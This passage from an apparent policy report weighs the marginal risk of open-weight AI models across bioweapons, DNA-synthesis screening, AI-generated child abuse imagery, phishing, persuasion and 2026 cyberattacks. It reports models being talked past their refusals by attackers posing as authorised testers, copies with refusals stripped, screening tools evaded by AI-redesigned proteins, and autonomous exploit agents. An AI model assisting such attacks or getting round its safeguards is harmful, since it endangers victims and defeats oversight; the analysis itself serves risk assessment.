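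The count is disputed too. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme did what its government wanted, which was to supply death squads with assassination weapons. Bleek lists only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was Aum's, and the other was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. If so, the case fits the theory, because he already had the skill and the material, but it also shows that one person can be enough. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made hundreds of people ill by contaminating food with salmonella, which took much less skill and killed nobody.

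The argument is stronger when it relies on how each programme got stuck. The American programme, which had money and leading universities behind it, and the Soviet one had similar problems moving and sharing knowledge. This supports the claim that most groups would need years and many would give up, but not the claim that no group will succeed, which matters most for a weapon that could start an epidemic.

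### The case of the self-taught bomber

Brent and McKelvey argue that AI developers should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier at all. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011, shortly before he shot dead 69 more. Breivik had no formal scientific training. He learned from the internet how to carry out several demanding chemical syntheses, obtained what he needed and built a working device. His notes, part laboratory diary and part manual for imitators, show that he had to choose between methods, adapt to what he had and work out why things had gone wrong.

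Brent and McKelvey use Breivik's notes, along with past efforts to document work on viruses, to identify what they call the elements of success in a technical project. They think a language model can put guidance on each element into words. They assert that Breivik's chemistry was considerably more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. By this reasoning, if a man with no training could do the harder work from web pages, someone with a model to answer questions should be able to do the easier work.

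They infer from this that the guidance the models gave them on one virus would apply to others, and that a user can get it by giving a plausible peaceful reason. More people could therefore attempt complicated biological work than before. They want developers to test models on each element of success, and controls on who can use the most powerful models and obtain sensitive tools.

Breivik is a problem for the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge theory, because he acquired the skill by persisting, without a mentor or team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that arguments of this kind define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that nobody has written down yet. Brent and McKelvey do stop counting knowledge as tacit once someone has put it into words, and this definition makes the barrier look smaller. The practical question is how much of the work can be explained in words. A few novices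 finished the 2026 laboratory trial without AI, which suggests that people who can learn as Breivik did may exist in biology too.

His case may not carry over fully. Aum succeeded at chemistry and failed at biology with the same resources. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination usually doesn't matter in chemistry, but a single stray bacterium can multiply until it takes over a culture. Beginners may take weeks to find out why their cultures died, if they ever do. Expertise with one organism also transfers poorly to another, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, so a group that switches organisms after a failure largely starts again.

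Brent and McKelvey also chose Breivik as an example because he succeeded. Nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up or got caught, so his case shows that success is possible but not how likely it is. His manifesto recommended biological weapons, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could make one. This is weak evidence that he couldn't, because he may never have tried.

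A reader who has worked with DNA replied to Olvera that the essay exaggerates, and that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for most of the handling it describes. The reader also thought Aum was exceptionally incompetent. Brent and McKelvey are concerned with contagious viruses, while Aum and the Stepnogorsk factory worked on agents that do not normally spread from person to person. The historical failures at mass production and spraying may therefore be less relevant to a contagious disease.

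### Materials and the screening of DNA orders

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that nobody can cause an outbreak with text alone. An attacker needs a dangerous organism or the genetic material to make one, supplies and equipment, and a place to work unnoticed without infecting himself. Ordinary laboratories buy most of the equipment, so governments can't control it the way they control uranium. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still favours export controls, because a programme that has to buy from scattered suppliers often ends up with parts that don't work well together.

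The supply of genetic material has changed more than that of any other item. Companies now make DNA to order, so a pathogen's genome no longer has to come from the pathogen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how these companies compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. This screening is particularly useful against local models because it does not depend on which model the customer used or whether anyone removed its refusals.

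Screening of DNA synthesis orders has poor coverage. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some others may screen without advertising it. In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, staff at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describe ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office and receiving it without any questions. About 34% of providers are in China, so American rules alone would leave a large gap.

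Screening also misses some of what it checks. In the Microsoft-led study *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and some screening tools could not reliably detect them. According to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*, the team generated more than 76,000 sequences from 72 proteins. After several vendors updated their software, the tools still missed about 3% of the variants that might still work, a rate that applies only to these disguised sequences and not to all dangerous orders. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The larger weakness is probably that some companies do not screen at all, which better software cannot fix.

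Governments in Britain, the EU, New Zealand and elsewhere have begun to move from voluntary to mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread abroad because foreign companies want American customers. On 5 November 2026 the United States issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, who must check customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

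The experts quoted there welcomed the policy and listed its gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought some of the key wording was too loose and noted that the policy covers only federally funded scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it leaves out machines already in use and other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the agency in charge would have enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules. The standard for what to screen was due to change in October, from sequences that resemble known threats to sequences that would act like them. Less than two weeks beforehand, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

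Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set two goals for 2030: more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies that keep attackers from learning which companies might let an order through. Even if 80% of companies screened, an attacker who knew which ones didn't would face little obstacle.

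DNA orders are only one route, since organisms also exist in nature and in laboratories. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* attributes American interceptions of suspicious biological material more to luck than to design. The materials bottleneck is real, but it depends partly on controls that governments are still building. Anyone who thinks open models are safe because materials are scarce has a strong reason to support those controls. An open letter of June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping drew support from both heads of major AI laboratories and AI skeptics. The letter, published in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed".

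### What could loosen the bottleneck

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would let untrained people make weapons. This record is a good reason for caution about the same prediction for AI, but it doesn't settle the matter. DNA synthesis did remove the need to possess the pathogen, even though the need for skill remained.

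AI coaching from images could replace part of what a mentor does. Olvera expects AI systems will be able to watch someone work and give feedback as they go. This could pass on some of the visual cues that people struggle to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. It would help less with skills that depend on touch, or with conditions that nobody is measuring. Of the possible changes, this one matters most for local models, because it could eventually run on a home computer without a provider monitoring its use.

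Contract laboratories let a customer pay someone else to do the skilled work. Olvera points out that no legitimate laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps, so an attacker would still have to do those himself. Her argument depends on proper regulation of the laboratories, and she concedes that the rules aren't yet in place.

Automation has gone furthest in well-funded companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Olvera says experts must set up such systems for each new kind of work. But even the most skeptical specialists she interviewed thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make skill easier to transfer. For now, the robots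 and contract laboratories mostly belong to businesses, which can check their customers much as DNA companies do. That check would disappear if private buyers could get cheap general-purpose robots.

### Why cyberattacks are different

An attacker who wants to break into computers needs a computer and, for much of the work, a copy of the target software, which is often free. He does not depend on a supplier for materials. If an attempt fails, he loses some computing time and can try again at once, whereas a failed culture in a biological weapons programme can waste weeks.

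Hacking also takes skill that people learn by practice, but a model can do much of the work itself. In a laboratory it can only tell a person what to do, unless someone has connected it to a robot, whereas on a computer it can write the code, run it, read the error and try something else. GLM-5.3 did this when it built exploits in Epoch AI's and Anthropic's tests. An exploit that works on one machine will also often work on others running the same software, with little of the adaptation that the staff at Stepnogorsk spent years on. Attacks on power stations and water systems may be a partial exception, because each plant has its own equipment and settings.

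The premise about materials and tacit knowledge therefore can't support a low estimate of cyber risk. A skeptic has to argue instead that defenders will repair their systems in time, or that attackers already had equally good tools.

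## Harms from image and voice models that already run at home

Image generators have run on home computers for longer than capable text models have, so they are the best available test of the premise that defenders adapt before a capability reaches local machines. OpenAI unveiled its hosted generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. In August, Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, which ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Defenders therefore had about four months to adapt. Convincing voice cloning on home machines followed soon after.

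### Counts of abusive images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse images online, saw its first AI-made examples in spring 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That was seven to nine months after Stable Diffusion came out. The table shows the AI-made material its analysts have confirmed since then, counting only what is realistic enough for British law to treat like photographs. It also shows how many reports children made about pictures of themselves.

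| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Reports that contained such material | 193 | 491 | no figure |
| Children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | no figure | 397 | 420 |

The 2024 figure for still images is inferred from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which puts the 2025 total for images and videos at 8,029, up 14% on the year before. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts found more still images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

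The dip in pictures in 2025 may mean that offenders moved to video, but it could also come from how the material is counted. Reports containing AI-made material led to an average of about 36 items each in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, so a few large collections can change the yearly total a lot. The number of reports is probably a better guide to the trend, and it rose by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

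AI-made images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, but the true share is probably higher. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that analysts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it and know that the event never happened. AI-made videos were also more extreme, with 65% in the most severe legal category compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

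The children's reports come from a British service that helps people under 18 get sexual pictures of themselves taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) notes that the "faked" category includes ordinary photo editing and that children have only been able to select it since 2025, so part of the rise may come from more of them using it. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the reports in the first half of 2026 involved illegal material, more than the 221 in all of 2025.

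American figures are far more dramatic but less informative. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects tips from technology companies and the public, recorded 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC says that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. According to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Amazon made such reports after scanning its AI training data and finding known photographs of real victims. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-made images.

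About 400,000 reports remain, and EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these are tips, not victims, and that many do not establish what part AI played. The most relevant category, people who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, had just over 7,000 reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for all kinds of suspected child exploitation. Quoting the 1.5 million as a count of AI-made abuse greatly overstates the problem, although 7,000 reports in a year is still a serious number.

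### Home computers or hosted services

Investigators have mostly pointed to local models. In 2023, IWF's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, said his team believed offenders had made the material it had seen with open-source software on their own computers, according to CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023). PetaPixel's *Grim Report Discovers First AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse Videos* (2024) reports that analysts found the first deepfake abuse videos in spring 2024, nine of them on one dark-web forum, and that many appeared to have been made with free open-source software. IWF wrote in March 2026 that open-source models "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders.

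Some forums ban members who try to make such images with hosted services like xAI's Grok Imagine. Members worry that a provider will keep records and that the police could trace them. This is unusually direct evidence against the premise that people can misuse hosted models anyway, because these offenders know about hosted models and avoid them, even though IWF estimates that open tools trail commercial ones by several months.

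That evidence covers only offenders on dark-web forums, who care a great deal about anonymity, and many other offenders apparently do not. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekâyla çocuk istismarı içeriklerinde yüzde 40'lık artış* (2026) reports that Grok produced sexualised images of children in early 2026 and that its operator admitted gaps in its safeguards. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a clothed photograph into a nude one, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes involving more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Teenagers who can use a convenient app have little reason to install a model themselves, though the app's operator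 may well be running an open-weight one.

No one can calculate what percentage of AI-generated abuse material comes from local models. The IWF's analysts watch forums where local models are popular, so their evidence probably overstates local use. NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate abuse material, but companies can only report what passes through their own servers. These reports therefore miss almost all local use, because someone who tries this at home isn't reported unless he later shares the result.

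The Grok case does show one difference between the two routes. X restricted Grok's photo editing after the complaints, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), but no one can do that to a model on a home computer.

### Why Kapoor and colleagues found a real marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as considerable for sexual images made without consent, and they thought defences would be hard to find. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But Photoshop takes skill, and a bot is a service that someone can shut down. A user can adapt an open image model to one particular person and share the adapted version, which people with no expertise can then use. In December 2025 IWF analysts found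 202 adapted models on a single dark-web forum, some of which imitated identified victims of abuse.

Existing defences did little to stop this. No equivalent of an email filter stands between a home image generator and its user, and the victim is harmed even if only a few classmates see the picture. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop image models from spreading, because many already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, but they thought authorities could crack down on the distribution of models adapted to make such images.

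Local models may create new offenders as well as equip existing ones. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the anonymity of a downloaded model makes it easier for people to seek out or create abuse material, partly because people offend more when they don't expect to be caught. They base this on theories of offending and did not count how many people would not otherwise have offended.

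### Fraud, spam and political persuasion

Fraud, spam and propaganda should be less sensitive to cheap production, because a message has to reach people and change what they do.

The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 49% of the world's email in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Capable open-weight text models spread during those years, but the share hardly changed. Spammers could already write more messages than they could deliver. However, these figures measure only volume, not whether better writing made each message more profitable.

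The writing does matter for targeted phishing. Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked the link in a generic message, and 54% clicked in messages that AI had researched and written. Messages from human experts also got 54%, so AI's advantage was lower cost. The study used hosted models from 2024, and models that run on laptops have since matched their general ability. A criminal still has to get past filters on real accounts, collect money and move it without getting caught. Better writing makes none of that easier, which is a reason to expect fraud to grow by much less than the fall in writing costs would suggest.

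Voice cloning is harder to assess. Telephone networks filter less than email does, and a familiar voice can persuade someone who would ignore a strange email. Cases are hard to count because victims often cannot tell whether a caller's voice was synthetic, and confirming that a voice was cloned does not establish whether a local model produced it. The best-known political case, in January 2024, reportedly involved a hosted service. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Less than three weeks later, US regulators ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls covered AI voices. They could act that fast because the law was already in place and the calls had to go through telephone companies. A cloned voice used in a single call to one person would not attract the same attention.

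*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. With that training, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Past-frontier models running at home can therefore persuade people, which counts against any claim that only frontier models have this ability.

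Participants in the experiment were paid to hold a conversation, whereas a propagandist has to find people willing to have one. Platforms can make that harder by removing networks of fake accounts, whichever model writes the messages. If people begin to take political advice from chatbots they already use, the companies that run those chatbots would gain more influence than someone with a local model.

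### How late the defences came

Rules aimed at AI-made sexual images came years after the images did. The table counts from August 2022, when Stable Diffusion's weights became public.

| Event | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| IWF sees AI-made abuse images | Spring 2023 | 7–9 |
| UK government announces an offence covering models made to generate abuse images | February 2025 | 30 |
| US Take It Down Act becomes law | May 2025 | 33 |
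| US platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | May 2026 | 45 |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery takes effect | December 2026 | 52 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The British offence, which carries a sentence of up to five years, was still going through Parliament in March 2026 and had become law by October. Text models that run on a laptop trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and legislatures took roughly four to nine times that long to put these measures into force.

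AI-made images of child abuse were already illegal in Britain, and platforms could voluntarily join a scheme that blocks known intimate images across several sites. But IWF notes that AI-made child abuse images are still not illegal in every EU country, and that an American district court held that the constitution may protect private possession of wholly AI-made material, though not its production.

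These delays count against assuming that any defender will use the time available. Governments had clear notice from the Telegram bot two years before Stable Diffusion, and they would probably have wasted a longer lag too. A supporter of the low-risk argument could fairly reply that legislatures caused these delays and that software companies move much faster, so the record for images should not be used to predict how quickly a browser gets patched.

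Removal duties apply to an image however it was made, so they also cover images made with local models. But they depend on the victim finding the image and on a platform controlling the place where it appears. Kapoor and colleagues doubted how well such laws would work against anonymous or encrypted channels. The IWF's latest count ends in June, about six weeks after the American duty began, which is too soon to judge the duty's effect.

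The EU ban can put pressure on companies that sell nudify apps, but it cannot remove models already on people's computers. The British offence covers the model file itself, though police can enforce it only if they find the file. The National Crime Agency says British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse of all kinds. Someone who makes images at home and never shares them is much less likely to be among them.

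## What happened to defenders in 2026

The events of 2026 came close to a real-world test of the premise that defenders adapt first. In April, Anthropic announced a hosted model that could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own, and gave selected defenders first access. Nearly five months later, anyone could download an open-weight model with similar skills. The test was imperfect because hosted models kept improving in the meantime and attackers used those too.

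### A head start for selected defenders

Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave trusted partners early access to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The magazine Mother Jones describes the partners as major companies and government agencies. Another OpenAI initiative, Patch the Planet, worked on shared software that no single company maintains.

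Anthropic warned in its announcement that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was less alarmed. He expected open-weight models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce an ability like this, and called that delay a blessing. He also guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 data-centre chips and cost about $10,000 a day, putting it out of most people's reach. He said these figures were rough, and they proved too optimistic. The open-weight equivalent came sooner, and Epoch AI later spent only about $1,000 on computing for each of its Firefox exploits.

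Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* reports that 36% of the weaknesses the company found through early access matched no catalogued flaw, often because they came from several gaps that an attacker could combine. The company sells this service, so it has a reason to stress what ordinary scanning misses. If the figure is roughly right, though, many weaknesses have no vendor patch to wait for, and each organisation has to find and fix its own.

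Some security specialists thought that restricting access did more harm than good. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe objected to the US government's temporary ban on the model. In his experience, testers whom companies hire to break into their networks succeed alarmingly often, so real attackers already have ways in. If a shortage of new flaws had been holding attackers back, he argued, AI would already have caused a visible surge in breaches. He wanted as many defenders as possible, including students and volunteers, to have the best models.

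Criminals were already getting useful help from AI during the head start. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case, from May. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. This one let them bypass two-factor login in a popular tool for managing computers. The group planned to attack many targets at once, but its own mistakes probably hindered the plan, and the vendor fixed the flaw after Google reported it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that finding the exploit early may have prevented its wide use. The criminals built the exploit about three months before GLM-5.3 existed, so they must have used a different model.

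### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. According to Axios, the company claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It acknowledged it could not control how people used the weights once they were public.

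With the three-month half-life from the earlier illustration, owners would fix only about 11% of the repairable systems in two weeks, even if every patch were ready on the first day. It is fairer to count from the announcement of Mythos in April, which gives a five-month lag. If finding the flaw takes two of those months, then by the same formula half of the repairable systems would still be exposed.

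The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out in late August. On September 4, the blogger jyn (2026) estimated in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that the hardware to run it cost $5,000 to $15,000, which some people could pay from savings. One user had got about 20 tokens a second from a machine costing around $6,000. A group called DealignAI had already published a copy with its refusals removed. jyn had no cyber scores for Flash and guessed that it would do about as well as the full model or slightly worse. That guess later got some support from an Anthropic test in which Flash combined two known Chrome flaws.

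jyn gives Glasswing and Daybreak credit for fixing many flaws but thinks "the hard part is *deployment*". Critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update, because an outage would be costly. A repaired version of Linux is no help to a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

### Black October

The largest event of the autumn involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server software outsiders can identify, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Two flaws in PHP let an attacker take control of the computer running a website. People had noted this type of weakness about two decades earlier but largely forgot it because they thought it was too hard to exploit. In August, researchers using new models from Google and OpenAI found a way to exploit it.

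Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, names the two groups that found the flaws. The AI firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models through Patch the Planet, and Google-owned Wiz used in-house models. Both reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, and a team led by Patch the Planet developed the fixes. Up to that point the head start had worked as its supporters had hoped, because defenders had found the flaws and could prepare a repair in private.

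Defenders could not keep the flaw secret for long. Dan Lorenc, who helped test the fixes, learned on Friday, October 16 that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same flaw independently by giving a frontier model a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, according to thezvi (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The team had a large hint, since it already knew that a serious flaw existed and roughly where. Amazon later reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw by October 17. The attackers may have found it themselves or heard about it from one of the growing number of people who knew.

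On October 20 the PHP Foundation announced that it would release fixes the next day. The notice gave website owners time to prepare, but it also showed potential attackers where to look. The embargo broke more than six hours before the planned release. Attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards, according to the head of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. These figures measure attackers' interest better than damage, because they count attempts rather than successful break-ins.

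The US National Security Agency advised anyone who could not update immediately to take their systems offline. Some government sites in Europe and Canada went down for updates. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, the bookmarking service Pinboard closed temporarily, and the Internet Archive was offline for part of a day. These precautions were disruptive, but they probably prevented much worse harm.

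Other incidents in the same few days led security workers to call the month "Black October". GitLab, which many companies use to store their code, fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity. Someone broke into LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies. Attackers also hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Researchers at the security company Claroty then showed that they could use AI to develop working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. The supermarket attackers could therefore have used AI, but no one has publicly confirmed that they did.

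The PHP episode gives mixed evidence about the adaptation window. Defenders reported the flaws first, and a fix existed before most attackers knew what to look for. But the public fix came about two months after a working exploit, and some attackers were already at work by then. The episode is poor evidence about open-weight models, because hosted and in-house frontier models found the flaws. After the fix became public, an open model could have helped an attacker study it, as Epoch AI's work on Firefox showed.

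### After October

Serious flaws kept appearing. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) from late November lists five critical flaws in NGINX, the most widely used open-source web server, and one in a part of Java that many business applications rely on. The Java flaw was hard to exploit and affected only certain processors. An attacker also compromised Optimizely, whose code runs on its customers' websites, and planted malicious code that reached 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN.

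A flaw in VMware vCenter, software that manages a company's virtual machines, is harder to reconcile with a defenders' lead. A suspected Chinese espionage group had exploited it since at least early September, more than two months before it was fixed. Defenders with early access to frontier models had been able to look for flaws like this one since April, but the attackers still found it first, though they may not have needed AI to do so.

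Defenders' tools also improved again. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers in November. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) credits it with helping to find the 81 flaws and to produce 948 Linux privilege escalation exploits, which let someone with limited access to a machine gain fuller control. Each exploit shows approved defenders something that needs fixing. By early December, hosted models had also got through AISI's hardened test network, so defenders already had another ability to prepare for.

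### What the flaw counts can show

Epoch AI counts the significant flaws that some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects report each month. According to Mother Jones, the number of critical ones in a typical month rose from a couple of dozen a few years ago to about 600 in 2026. Google's analysts found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. In October, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude.

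These counts do not measure how unsafe software is. The PHP flaws were in the code for years but entered the statistics only in October 2026. As with the Firefox fixes, disclosing a flaw protects people who install the fix and helps attackers target those who do not.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital runs software affected by 5% of the flaws in a count like Epoch AI's. When the count rises from 24 a month to 600, the hospital's share rises from about one a month to 30. If its staff can test and install fixes for only ten a month, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 120 publicly documented, unfixed flaws after half a year. A browser user whose updates install automatically gets every fix with no backlog. The real difference is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, since one update can fix hundreds of flaws at once, as Microsoft's did.

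The number of flaws that attackers used is a better measure of whether exposure rose. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's count of zero-days used by attackers, which averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 until August, when it jumped to 22. The rise from 8 to 11 is modest compared with the doubling of disclosures, which suggests that defenders found many of the additional flaws. The August jump is more worrying, although it is only one month, and a single group using several flaws could account for part of it. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August at the earliest, so they cannot explain most of the jump.

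By contrast, another count fell in the same month. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 flaws that the security company thought organisations should fix first, 14% fewer than in July. Its analysts choose flaws by the danger they pose, and 31 of the 73 came from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Most newly disclosed flaws evidently never become urgent. All these figures stop before October, so they cannot show how Black October affected the trend.

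Exploits that did not work also wasted defenders' time. After the PHP fixes came out, hundreds of them appeared online, many probably written by AI, and security staff had to check each one in case it was real.

### Which models attackers used

Supporters and critics of the low-risk argument both need to know how many of these attacks depended on open-weight models. Investigators have named models in several cases but have rarely established where those models were running.

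| Activity | Models | Where they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | OpenAI's and Google's | Hosted or in-house |
| Campaign reported in July | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service |
| Cairn intrusions, August and September | GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek V4 models | Unknown |
| Attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions, reported in October | Anthropic's, Moonshot's and SpaceXSI's | At least partly hosted |
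| ARTEX campaign, October | Mostly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | Unknown |
| exploit_agent, reported in November | Several frontier and local models | Both |

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported the July case. The attacker used DeepSeek's paid service to find targets and launch attacks without supervision, and gave it orders through Telegram. He had also tried Claude Code, but Western providers' safeguards blocked his attacks, according to Forkast. The case supports the premise that people can misuse hosted models anyway, but the protection on the strongest models did have an effect, because he chose the hosted model with the weakest safeguards. The attackers in Latin America got further with American models, partly by passing off the targets as harmless test systems.

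Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes intrusions in which open-weight models did much of the hacking. The attackers used Cairn, free software that gives a model a goal and lets it choose one action after another. In August and September, they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including chip suppliers and human rights groups, and broke into or took data from 10 of them. Thirteen operations used GLM-5.2 and twelve used DeepSeek models. Unit 42 believes that one Chinese-speaking operator or a small team ran all the operations, and judges with moderate confidence that they were China-linked intelligence gathering.

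The attackers got both companies' models to cooperate by saying that the work was authorised security testing. At an American teachers' union, the software recorded access to more than a million members' records. Cairn ran on a server in Hong Kong, which could have used either downloaded copies of the models or the developers' paid services. The attackers had obtained some shared passwords beforehand, so the AI did not do all the work.

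In October, the espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a similar framework, ARTEX, to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine. In one of them, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. Even if that took all 11 days, it would average nearly 1,500 tokens a second. Much of this was probably repeated text that a server can store and reuse, but the workload still looks better suited to a data centre than a home computer.

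The same page covers a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Kaspersky found that the attackers ran their model on their own control server. If that description is accurate, no provider could have cut off their access to the model. The attackers used a server rather than a laptop, but the result is the same for a victim.

The clearest sign of local use is exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involved. Google had never seen attackers automate the whole process. The operator seemed mostly interested in French media and education websites. Business Standard's *Google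 flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* confirms that some of the models were locally hosted, but the operator had also stored keys for paid services. No one can tell how much the local models added without knowing which model wrote each exploit.

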